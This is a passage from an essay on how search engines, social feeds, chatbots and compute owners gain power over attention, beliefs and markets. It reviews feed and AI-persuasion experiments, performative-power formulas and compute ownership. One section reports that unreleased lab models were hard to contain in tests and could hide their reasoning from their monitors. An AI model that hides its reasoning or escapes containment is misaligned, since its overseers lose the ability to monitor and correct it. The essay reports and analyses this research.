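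Use of assistants is spread more evenly among companies than use of search engines, and is becoming more so. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025) found that 22% of people in six countries used ChatGPT weekly. In a July 2026 YouGov survey of US AI users, summarised in EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, 33.7% preferred ChatGPT, 18.2% Google's Gemini and 8.2% Microsoft's Copilot. Both surveys asked about AI use in general, so the shares for news may differ.

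### Advertising in and around answers

Google can answer questions without giving up its advertising. Xu and colleagues saw its advertisements on pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview, and in the experiment people clicked on advertisements equally often with and without overviews. Such clicks were rare, so the experiment could have missed a small change. Still, the evidence suggests that overviews prevent only visits that earn Google nothing.

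The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, an article about a report by the traffic analysts Similarweb, describes advertisements also spreading through ChatGPT. A reader can recognise a labelled advertisement beside an answer and ignore it. If an operator let advertisers influence which hotel or medicine the answer itself recommends, the reader would be much less likely to notice, because there would be no list of alternatives to compare it with.

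### Whether rival assistants spread the power

A more hopeful reading of these figures is that assistants are finally giving Google some competition. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use search engines less as a result, and that search engines lose more from this than news sites do. Under Hardt and colleagues' model, the more closely assistants can replace a search engine, the less Google can impose on its users.

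So far the change is modest. The Digital News Report found that the share of people under 35 who mainly reach news through search had dropped by 3 percentage points, while older people's habits had not changed. Two of the new gatekeepers, Google and Microsoft, already own the search engines that Americans use most. According to EMARKETER, Google's Gemini gained 6.8 points among US users between February and July 2026 and Microsoft's Copilot gained 3, while ChatGPT lost 5.9. Both companies were thus regaining some of the share that ChatGPT had taken. Similarweb's data on visits also show gains for assistants from newer companies, including Anthropic's Claude, Perplexity and China's DeepSeek.

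Having more gatekeepers does not necessarily expose people to more sources. Suppose a hundred people who all used Google move in equal numbers to four assistants, each run by a different company. No company now selects sources for more than 25 of them, which reduces Google's power. But each person still gets one company's selection at a time, with fewer sources in view than before. If all four assistants rely on the same few sites, attention could become more concentrated on those sites even though more companies share the market.

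At present, most people who get news from chatbots also have other sources. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of them as "news lovers", compared with 22% of all respondents, and finds that they use more outlets and platforms than other people. The participants who escaped from AI Mode show that some users will also make an effort to avoid an interface they dislike. But competition puts less pressure on a company over changes its users do not notice, and hardly anyone in the experiment noticed when the overviews disappeared.

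## How far control of attention changes beliefs and choices

Clicks show what people looked at, but a gatekeeper has power over their politics only if it also changes what they think or do. A feed full of crime stories could make readers rank crime higher among the country's problems, an effect communication researchers call agenda-setting. It could also convince them that crime is rising or change how they vote, but none of these effects guarantees the others.

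### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest early tests took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. But their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other) did not change detectably.

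Another experiment in the series, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), covered 23,377 Facebook users. The researchers cut what these people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Eight measures of attitude, including belief in false claims, did not change measurably. A third experiment, on reshared posts, also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions, according to Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

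The samples were large enough to make big effects of these particular changes unlikely. But the chronological feed showed people both more untrustworthy content and less uncivil content, which could have moved attitudes in opposite directions.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested the effect of leaving the platforms altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid 27% of them to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, while the rest deactivated for only one week. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but that result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Techdirt's *Social Media's Electoral Power* concludes that social media seems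 to have had a minimal impact on the election. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it measured only what happens to individuals who leave while everybody else stays.

Control of attention may affect what people know more than what they think. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, in which people who left Facebook were slightly happier but less well informed.

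### Reordering the feed on X

The Meta experiments all removed something users were already used to. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching an algorithmic feed on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological one. Without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned US users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

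Switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions among people who had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (42.5% against 37.8%). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it changed none of these things.

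The 4.7-point effect is the most direct evidence of agenda-setting from any of these feed experiments, but it doesn't separate agenda-setting from changes in political opinion. Opinions on Trump and Ukraine also shifted, and someone who has become more conservative may rank crime higher for that reason. The estimate comes from about 1,200 people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. An index of all the questions on policy and current news is more reliable, and it shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents.

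The content of the feeds suggests a possible cause. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appear in a chronological feed. This would explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, and perhaps why the Meta experiments found none either. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because people who choose a chronological feed may respond differently from those who accept the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not adjust for personality.

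A more targeted change to the feed did affect polarisation. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. For a week, a browser extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer of these posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are only just statistically significant, but they point in opposite directions,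 as they should if the posts were the cause. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

These two results are compatible because Gauthier and colleagues measured the effect of the ranking X used in 2023, while Piccardi and colleagues tested what a different ranking could do. A null result for the algorithm in use therefore does not rule out high performative power.

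*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to each treated person's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. One favoured posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, and another inserted news from a range of credible outlets. On average, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. That equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth, which the researchers put at 0.6 degrees a year, but it is a small change on a 100-degree scale. They found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

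Six months of exposure produced a change no larger than Piccardi and colleagues found after one week, which suggests that such effects don't simply grow with longer exposure. But the comparison is loose because the posts were different and Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if platforms adopted these rankings, partly because people who write posts would then have a reason to write differently.

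### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can answer a reader's particular objections, while a feed can only choose among posts that other people have written. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinion, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

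| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight hours of paid time on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They improved by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

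The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when its speed and message length were limited. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12, so its advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The contest also took place in writing, which favors fast writers, so it does not show that an AI would beat a canvasser speaking in person at someone's door.

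The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were almost no more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. The AI could raise their belief as well as lower it. But an instruction to state only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. Whoever sets the model's instructions therefore holds much of the power in such a conversation. Persuasiveness also varied by model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen,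 Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

People give up nothing by stating an opinion in a survey, so Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations. After a conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The sums were small, and people were giving away money they had only just received.

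*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on actions can be unrelated, so a large change in opinion is a poor guide to how many people will act on it.

The experiment closest to everyday use found the weakest effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent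 to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points.

### Dose, awareness, competing messages and decay

Most of the gap between 1 point and 21 probably comes from how much argument people received. Few people discuss a given economic policy with an assistant very often, so eight weeks of use could include very little persuasion, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. Feeds also expose people to little argument, since a user can scroll past a political post in a second. The format adds to the difference. The media researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes a study of more than 42,000 people in which conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages.

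Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is convincing for a chatbot that waits for the user to raise the subject. Their experiment did not test one that steers the conversation toward the subject. Steering would expose users to more persuasion, but they would also be more likely to notice it.

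Simon makes the related argument that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Companies that run feeds and assistants have already solved part of this problem, but people who use an assistant for recipes have not agreed to hear about tax policy.

It is less clear how much it helps people to know that an AI may try to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and warning them beforehand made no detectable difference. Their belief still fell by 9 points out of 100. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI was told to argue without facts or reasoning. In politics, by contrast, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief instruction about AI offers some protection.

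Knowing that an AI is trying to persuade them may affect people more before a conversation starts than during it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and the United Kingdom saw openly persuasive outreach by AI as a greater threat to their freedom than outreach without that aim. It also made people in the UK less willing to take part, though the American result fell just short of statistical significance. Participants in a paid experiment have already agreed to talk, so researchers can measure how well an argument works on them but not how many people would have refused the conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message as a separate step that must come before accepting it.

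In real life, opponents can also reply. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, a later correction reversed the increase in conspiracy belief. Rival campaigns may similarly cancel each other out, leaving little net change even if both persuade well. But this can happen only if the reply reaches the same people. A gatekeeper that promotes one side can also make the other side's reply harder to find, and none of these experiments tested both effects together.

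Persuasive conversations lose most of their effect over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the original conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people in the charity experiment had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect. The AI's remaining 1.9 points are notable, though, for a single chat that most people had probably forgotten.

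### Small shifts in a large electorate

If a gatekeeper reaches 40% of voters and moves 1% of them from candidate B to candidate A, 0.4% of all voters switch. With ten million voters, A gains 40,000 votes and B loses 40,000, so the margin between them changes by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. The gatekeeper changes the winner only if A would otherwise have lost by less than that.

This estimate is probably high if the 1% comes from the covert chatbot, because Velez and colleagues measured opinion on one policy, and people may change that opinion without changing their vote. It also assumes that nobody tries to persuade people the other way. If the gatekeeper stopped months before the election and the effect faded to about 14% of its original size, as it did in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 5,600 people would still switch.

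Open persuasion could achieve the same 0.4 points with far fewer people. At 21 points per conversation, it would take about 190,000 voters, or 1.9% of the electorate, though each would have to sit through a conversation. Simon quotes an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those prices, 40,000 votes would cost $1.9 million to $3 million with AI and $4 million without it. The real cost could be higher, since a campaign would presumably reach the easiest people first. A gatekeeper that can move 40,000 votes by adjusting its own system therefore has a considerable advantage, though well short of control over the election, because it spends almost nothing while its opponents would have to spend a few million dollars to undo the effect.

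Getting supporters to vote can matter as much as changing minds. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections in which researchers randomised which of 61 million Facebook users saw messages encouraging them to vote. They estimated that the message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, roughly one in a thousand of those users, and another 280,000 indirectly, through their friends. A message shown to everybody need not favour either party, but if a platform showed it only to likely supporters of one candidate, the same small effect would favour that candidate.

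Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies can already use very persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working outside experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that AI persuasion is shifting election results by large amounts. It is a much weaker reason to doubt small shifts, because so many things affect election results that nobody could detect a shift of 0.4 points without a randomised comparison.

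### Years of exposure, and everyone at once

People use feeds for years, and experiments on them last for weeks or months. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary of the X experiment, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift quickly while party loyalty may take far longer to move. The long-run effect depends on how fast each change fades. If exposure adds e points a week and a fraction d of the total fades each week, the effect stops growing when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, at

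x = e/d

Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up gives a rough value for d. If 14% of an effect is left after ten months, and the same share of what remains disappears each week, that share is about 4.4%. At that rate, a covert chatbot that had moved opinion by 1 point after eight weeks could move it by at most about 3.3 points, however long it continued. In the example above, the shift in the electorate would grow from 0.4 points to at most about 1.3.

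The assumption that changes in opinion fade steadily is important. If they instead fade quickly at first and then hardly at all, the lasting part of each change could accumulate for years. The accounts that people follow on X may be an example of a lasting effect, since they stay in place until the user removes them. But people may also get used to a feed's slant and begin to discount it.

Experiments also miss effects that reach everyone. They compare people whose feeds were changed with people whose feeds were not, but both groups live in the same country. If politicians become angrier because angry posts spread further, both groups hear the angrier speeches and the comparison shows no difference. The Facebook voting experiment found most of its effect among friends of the people who got the message, so measuring only the recipients would have missed most of the effect. Exposing everyone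 could also weaken an effect, because rivals would reply and journalists would report on what the platform was doing.

Surveys that follow the same people can cover longer periods, but they make it harder to separate cause from effect. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* cites one from 2016 that found no clear relation between Facebook use and false political beliefs among American adults. A better test would change the feed for whole towns chosen at random and leave it unchanged in others, so that neighbours, local newspapers and candidates could react. It would have to last years, and only the platforms could run it on that scale.

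## Power from prediction and computing capacity

The experiments on feeds and chatbots measured the effects of what people see. A firm can also gain power over people by using forecasts they never see. Suppose a shop has two customers for an umbrella, one willing to pay £10 and the other £20. With a single price, the shop can take at most £20, by selling to both at £10 or to one at £20. If it can predict what each will pay and quote them separate prices, it can take £30. The shop has gained power over them in Lazar's sense by changing their options, without changing their tastes or competing for their attention. Competition limits this power, as it does in search. Once another shop sells the same umbrella to anyone for £10, the first shop gains nothing from predicting that one customer would pay £20.

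### Private and public forecasts

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private forecasts, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can change them. The holder of a private forecast gains by acting on it, for example by refusing a loan or contacting a wavering voter before a rival does.

Public forecasts are harder to get right because people react to them. If a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies with the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose the share of drivers who take a bypass is 80% minus 0.6 times the share that the service forecasts.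 A forecast of 20% then sends 68% of drivers there, but a forecast of 50% sends exactly 50%. To find that number, the service has to know how drivers respond to its forecasts, and a platform that can experiment on its users can learn this much more easily than an outside economist.

Forecasts about individuals are often poor, particularly for rare events. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 customers are about to move house, and its model correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The model flags 5,750 people, of whom only 800, about 14%, are about to move. This list would be useful to a removal firm, because it is 14 times better than choosing customers at random, but a landlord who used it to decide which leases to renew would be wrong about six in every seven tenants on it. Poor individual forecasts therefore do little to weaken a firm that profits on average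 over many people, and those it misjudges may never learn why they got a worse offer.

### Learning and steering

A firm can get better forecasts by improving its model, which Hardt and colleagues call learning, or by changing the people it is forecasting, which they call steering. A video platform learns when it fits a model to records of what viewers have watched. It steers when it rewards video makers for consistency, so that their audiences become more predictable, or recommends addictive videos to keep viewers watching. Learning needs only past data, while steering also requires knowing how people will react, which platforms can find out through randomised experiments.

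The paper separates the two with a formula for performative risk, the average error of a model once it is in use and people have reacted to it:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [ R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ) ]

φ is the model the firm uses now and θ is the one it might adopt. R(φ, θ) is the average error of θ in predicting people's behaviour under φ, and R(θ, θ) is its average error once the firm adopts θ and behaviour changes. Learning reduces the first term. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by the change in behaviour, and a firm that steers people tries to make it negative.

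Suppose a platform forecasts how long each person will watch per day, and its new model would be wrong by 12 minutes on average if viewers carried on as before. Once the model is in use, the platform recommends long series that viewers tend to finish, and the average error falls to 7 minutes. The performative risk is 12 + (7 − 12) = 7. The five-minute drop came from making people's viewing more regular, but an outsider who sees only the final figure may conclude that the platform understands its viewers better.

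A firm can also shape behaviour without trying to. Many companies regularly retrain their models on recent data, which already reflect the effects of the previous model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that under certain conditions, this process settles on a model that is the best predictor of the behaviour it produces. In this situation, which they compare to an echo chamber, the firm sees no reason in its data to change the model, although a different one might predict better once people had adapted to it.

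Performative power, the largest average change in behaviour a firm could cause, limits how much it can gain from steering. If θ_L is the model that comes from learning alone and θ_S is the best model when steering is allowed, then

PR(θ_L) ≤ PR(θ_S) + 4KP

where P is performative power and K is the most that the error can change when behaviour changes by one unit. The reasoning is short. No algorithm can move behaviour by more than P on average from where it is now, so behaviour under any two algorithms differs by at most 2P, and a model's error by at most 2KP. The proof needs this step once for each of the two models, which gives 4KP. In the viewing example, K is 1 if viewing time is all that changes. A platform that could shift viewing by only half a minute a day could then reduce its error by at most 2 minutes through steering, and might as well study its viewers as they are.

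This result is useful mainly for ruling out steering. When performative power is 15 minutes, the limit is 60 minutes, and an investigator can learn almost nothing from that. A firm that could steer may also choose not to. Low performative power doesn't rule out power from learning. An insurer that can't change how its customers drive may still use what it learns about them to refuse cover.

### Assistants that remember

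When an assistant stores its conversations, its operator can use them both to learn about users and to steer them. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, describe an imbalance that arises when one side can record, keep, retrieve and combine a shared history much better than the other, and can choose which parts to bring up. This differs from ordinary secrecy because the user took part in every conversation but has forgotten most of what was said. The imbalance exists even if the operator never takes advantage of it.

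Dorri and Zwick suggest several ways an AI assistant's memory of past conversations could give its provider power. A financial assistant might remind a user that they regretted last January's impulse purchases, either to help the user or to sell a savings product. If the user disputes a refused loan, the provider can cite old conversations, while the user has only their own memory. Years of conversations also form a detailed record of the user's fears, temptations and money troubles, which shows where they are easiest to influence.

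An assistant's memory of a user can also make it harder for that user to switch to another. Suppose two assistants are each worth 8 to a new user, and a long shared history adds 2. Someone who has used one for years gets 10 from it and would get 8 from the other. In Hardt and colleagues' model, this surplus of 2 is the most effort the user will put up with before leaving. If the user could take the history along, both assistants would be worth 10, and the surplus and the operator's power would both be zero.

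Dorri and Zwick's paper is conceptual and contains no data, and nobody has yet tested its hypotheses. One is that an assistant's memory improves well-being up to a point and reduces it beyond that, as people begin to feel watched and censor themselves. Another is that memory makes switching harder and concentrates the market, though less so where users can move their histories. The second seems more likely to hold, since it assumes only that people dislike starting again. But a user who can read, correct and export the whole record may gain more from it than the operator does, and for many everyday tasks a new assistant could probably learn enough in a few days. An experiment could settle much of this by turning memory on for randomly chosen new users and later measuring how many accept a good offer from a rival.

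### Who owns the computing capacity

Large-scale prediction needs chips as well as data. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns these chips and measures their capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about 5 million, mostly in chips of its own design. The table's estimates of use come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and are more tentative.

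| Company or group | Measure | Share of world AI computing, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | Owned | 71% |
| Google alone | Owned | About 25% |
| Meta alone | Owned | About 10% |
| All Chinese companies | Owned | Just over 5% |
| OpenAI | Used | 10–15% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta | Used | Probably under half |

Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI reports that the five American companies in the first row held 63% in early 2024, while the Chinese share has fallen. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be significant, but Epoch AI doubts that it amounts to the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. The Chinese figure also covers only companies, so it does not measure what the Chinese government controls.

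American companies build data centres in many countries, so ownership does not show where the capacity is located. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's July 2026 count of the largest sites, including some under construction. Only three of the top 60 belonged to China. The counted sites represent about 27% of the world's capacity, so they are a rough guide to where the rest is.

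These figures date quickly. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the quarter to June 2026, 87% more than a year earlier (Chen, 2026, *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*). Governments can also change who gets chips. After the United States tightened its export controls, Nvidia paused official sales to China, and Huawei, a Chinese company, became China's main source of AI computing power.

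### What a large holder can do

The main advantage of a large stock of chips is speed. A training run that takes three months on a million chips would take two and a half years on a hundred thousand. If world capacity kept growing at its recent rate, it would be about twenty times larger by the time the smaller holder finished, and that holder's model would be long out of date. A large holder can also try many ideas at once and run more copies of a finished model to answer customers, search for software flaws or forecast what millions of people will do.

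Owners of AI chips mainly rent out their computing capacity, develop AI models and run their own products, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Running their own products connects computing directly to attention. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI computing for the systems that choose posts and advertisements. A competitor that copied the design of such a system might still be unable to afford running it for billions of people.

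Even the leading AI laboratories depend on companies that rent out chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, although Google's models compete with its own. In 2026, Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use data centres belonging to another rival, xAI.

Companies that rent large amounts of computing capacity also have some power over their providers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Few providers would want to lose such a customer, and Anthropic can divide its business among several of them. A university or a small company has no such leverage. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen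 by about 30% during the year, probably because the two leading laboratories were buying so much.

A shortage of energy does not explain why so few hold so much computing capacity. In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) estimates the most computing a civilisation could support by multiplying its total power supply, the fraction it devotes to computing and the number of operations it gets from each joule. Data centres of all kinds used only about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, so the ceiling is far above present use. Sharma concludes that politics and economics decide who has access, and that physical capacity is not the main limit. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to build chip factories and power lines. These delays make capacity scarce in practice and give its present owners their advantage.

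### Stronger models kept inside the laboratories

A laboratory with enough computing capacity can train a model and keep it for itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that their staff are debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use. Mills relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but public results support part of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

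A company with such a model gains power when it can use the model to affect others in ways they cannot prepare for, such as by finding flaws in a competitor's software or predicting a market. Having the model does not by itself give the company power over anyone. If it publishes a proof, for example, it gives its knowledge away. Outsiders have trouble judging this power because they don't have access to the model and so cannot test it.

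The companies have a serious reason for holding these models back. Mills's sources say the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some could hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Releasing such a model would spread both its abilities and its dangers. Keeping it inside the company does not remove the danger, as an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills. By Lazar's test, a model that its company cannot control may also hold power of its own.

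Some insiders favour a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and let outsiders use them only through particular products, such as products for science. This would share some of the benefits, but the companies would still decide which questions anyone could ask.

### The restricted cryptography findings

The clearest recent case of AI producing private knowledge concerns the encryption that protects internet traffic. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption methods. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their research methods. They also began moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum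 computers. It relies on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. The companies had planned to finish the move several years from now but now aim to do so in the first half of 2027.

Knowledge of the details spread in stages. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed but could not share everything he knew. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common cryptographic methods. People who had not been briefed received instructions without the evidence. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, told operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography,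 and that British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also called for a faster transition.

This closely fits the definition of informational power. A small group with private knowledge is changing what thousands of organisations do, and most of them cannot check whether the urgency is justified. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies said the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed that the discovery exists, so the public does not have to rely on the companies' word alone. But neither assurance lets an independent cryptographer examine the mathematics.

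Publishing methods for breaking encryption in full could do more harm than keeping them secret, since attackers might learn them before hospitals and banks had replaced their systems. Even quick replacement would not protect messages that have already been copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Anyone with both the methods and a large store of old messages might therefore have an advantage for years.

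For new messages, the advantage should shrink as organisations change their systems. It may also be hard to keep, because the weaknesses have always been there for others to find. If two companies found some separately within a few months, a third well-equipped group could probably do the same. The companies argue for continuing such research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is persuasive for flaws that others can find with comparable models.

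### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run, limit how long a laboratory can keep an ability to itself. The best of them are some months behind the leading public models. In May, Epoch AI described open-weight models from companies such as China's DeepSeek as "not too far behind in quality". Open-weight models are further behind the laboratories' unreleased models, but nobody outside the laboratories can measure by how much.

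A lead of several months gives a company little lasting power over people who want help with letters or recipes, since they can soon get similar help elsewhere. But it is ample time to find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Publishing a model's parameters is also risky, because the developer cannot take them back if attackers turn out to be using them.

Open weights spread models much more than they spread computing capacity. An organisation with no chips of its own can run an open-weight model in a data centre belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It then no longer depends on the laboratory that trained the model, but it still depends on one of the largest owners of chips.

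## Self-reinforcing cycles and where they weaken

A company that rents out chips can spend the income on more chips, and a search engine can learn from its users' clicks to improve its results and attract more users. Both are self-reinforcing cycles, in which having power makes it easier to gain more. These cycles do not always end in monopoly. Suppose a service gains 100 users, and each group of new users attracts another group r times its size. If r is 0.5, the gains are 100, 50, 25 and so on, and they approach a total of 200. The total is 100/(1 − r) as long as r is below 1. If r is 1 or more, growth continues until something else stops it, such as a better rival or a shortage of people to recruit. The outcome therefore depends on how strong the cycle is, which researchers have tried to measure in some cases.

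### Popularity attracts attention

People tend to choose what others have chosen, and ranking systems encourage this by putting popular things where more people see them. A simple rule describes the effect. If two sources have shares s and 1 − s of the users, a newcomer picks the first with probability

p = s^g / (s^g + (1 − s)^g)

The exponent g sets how strongly popularity attracts newcomers. If g is 0, they ignore popularity and choose at random. Network researchers use the term preferential attachment for the general pattern in which things with many users or links gain new ones faster. The long-run results in the table come from *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2018).

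| g | Leader's chance of getting the next newcomer, from a 60/40 split | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | The shares even out |
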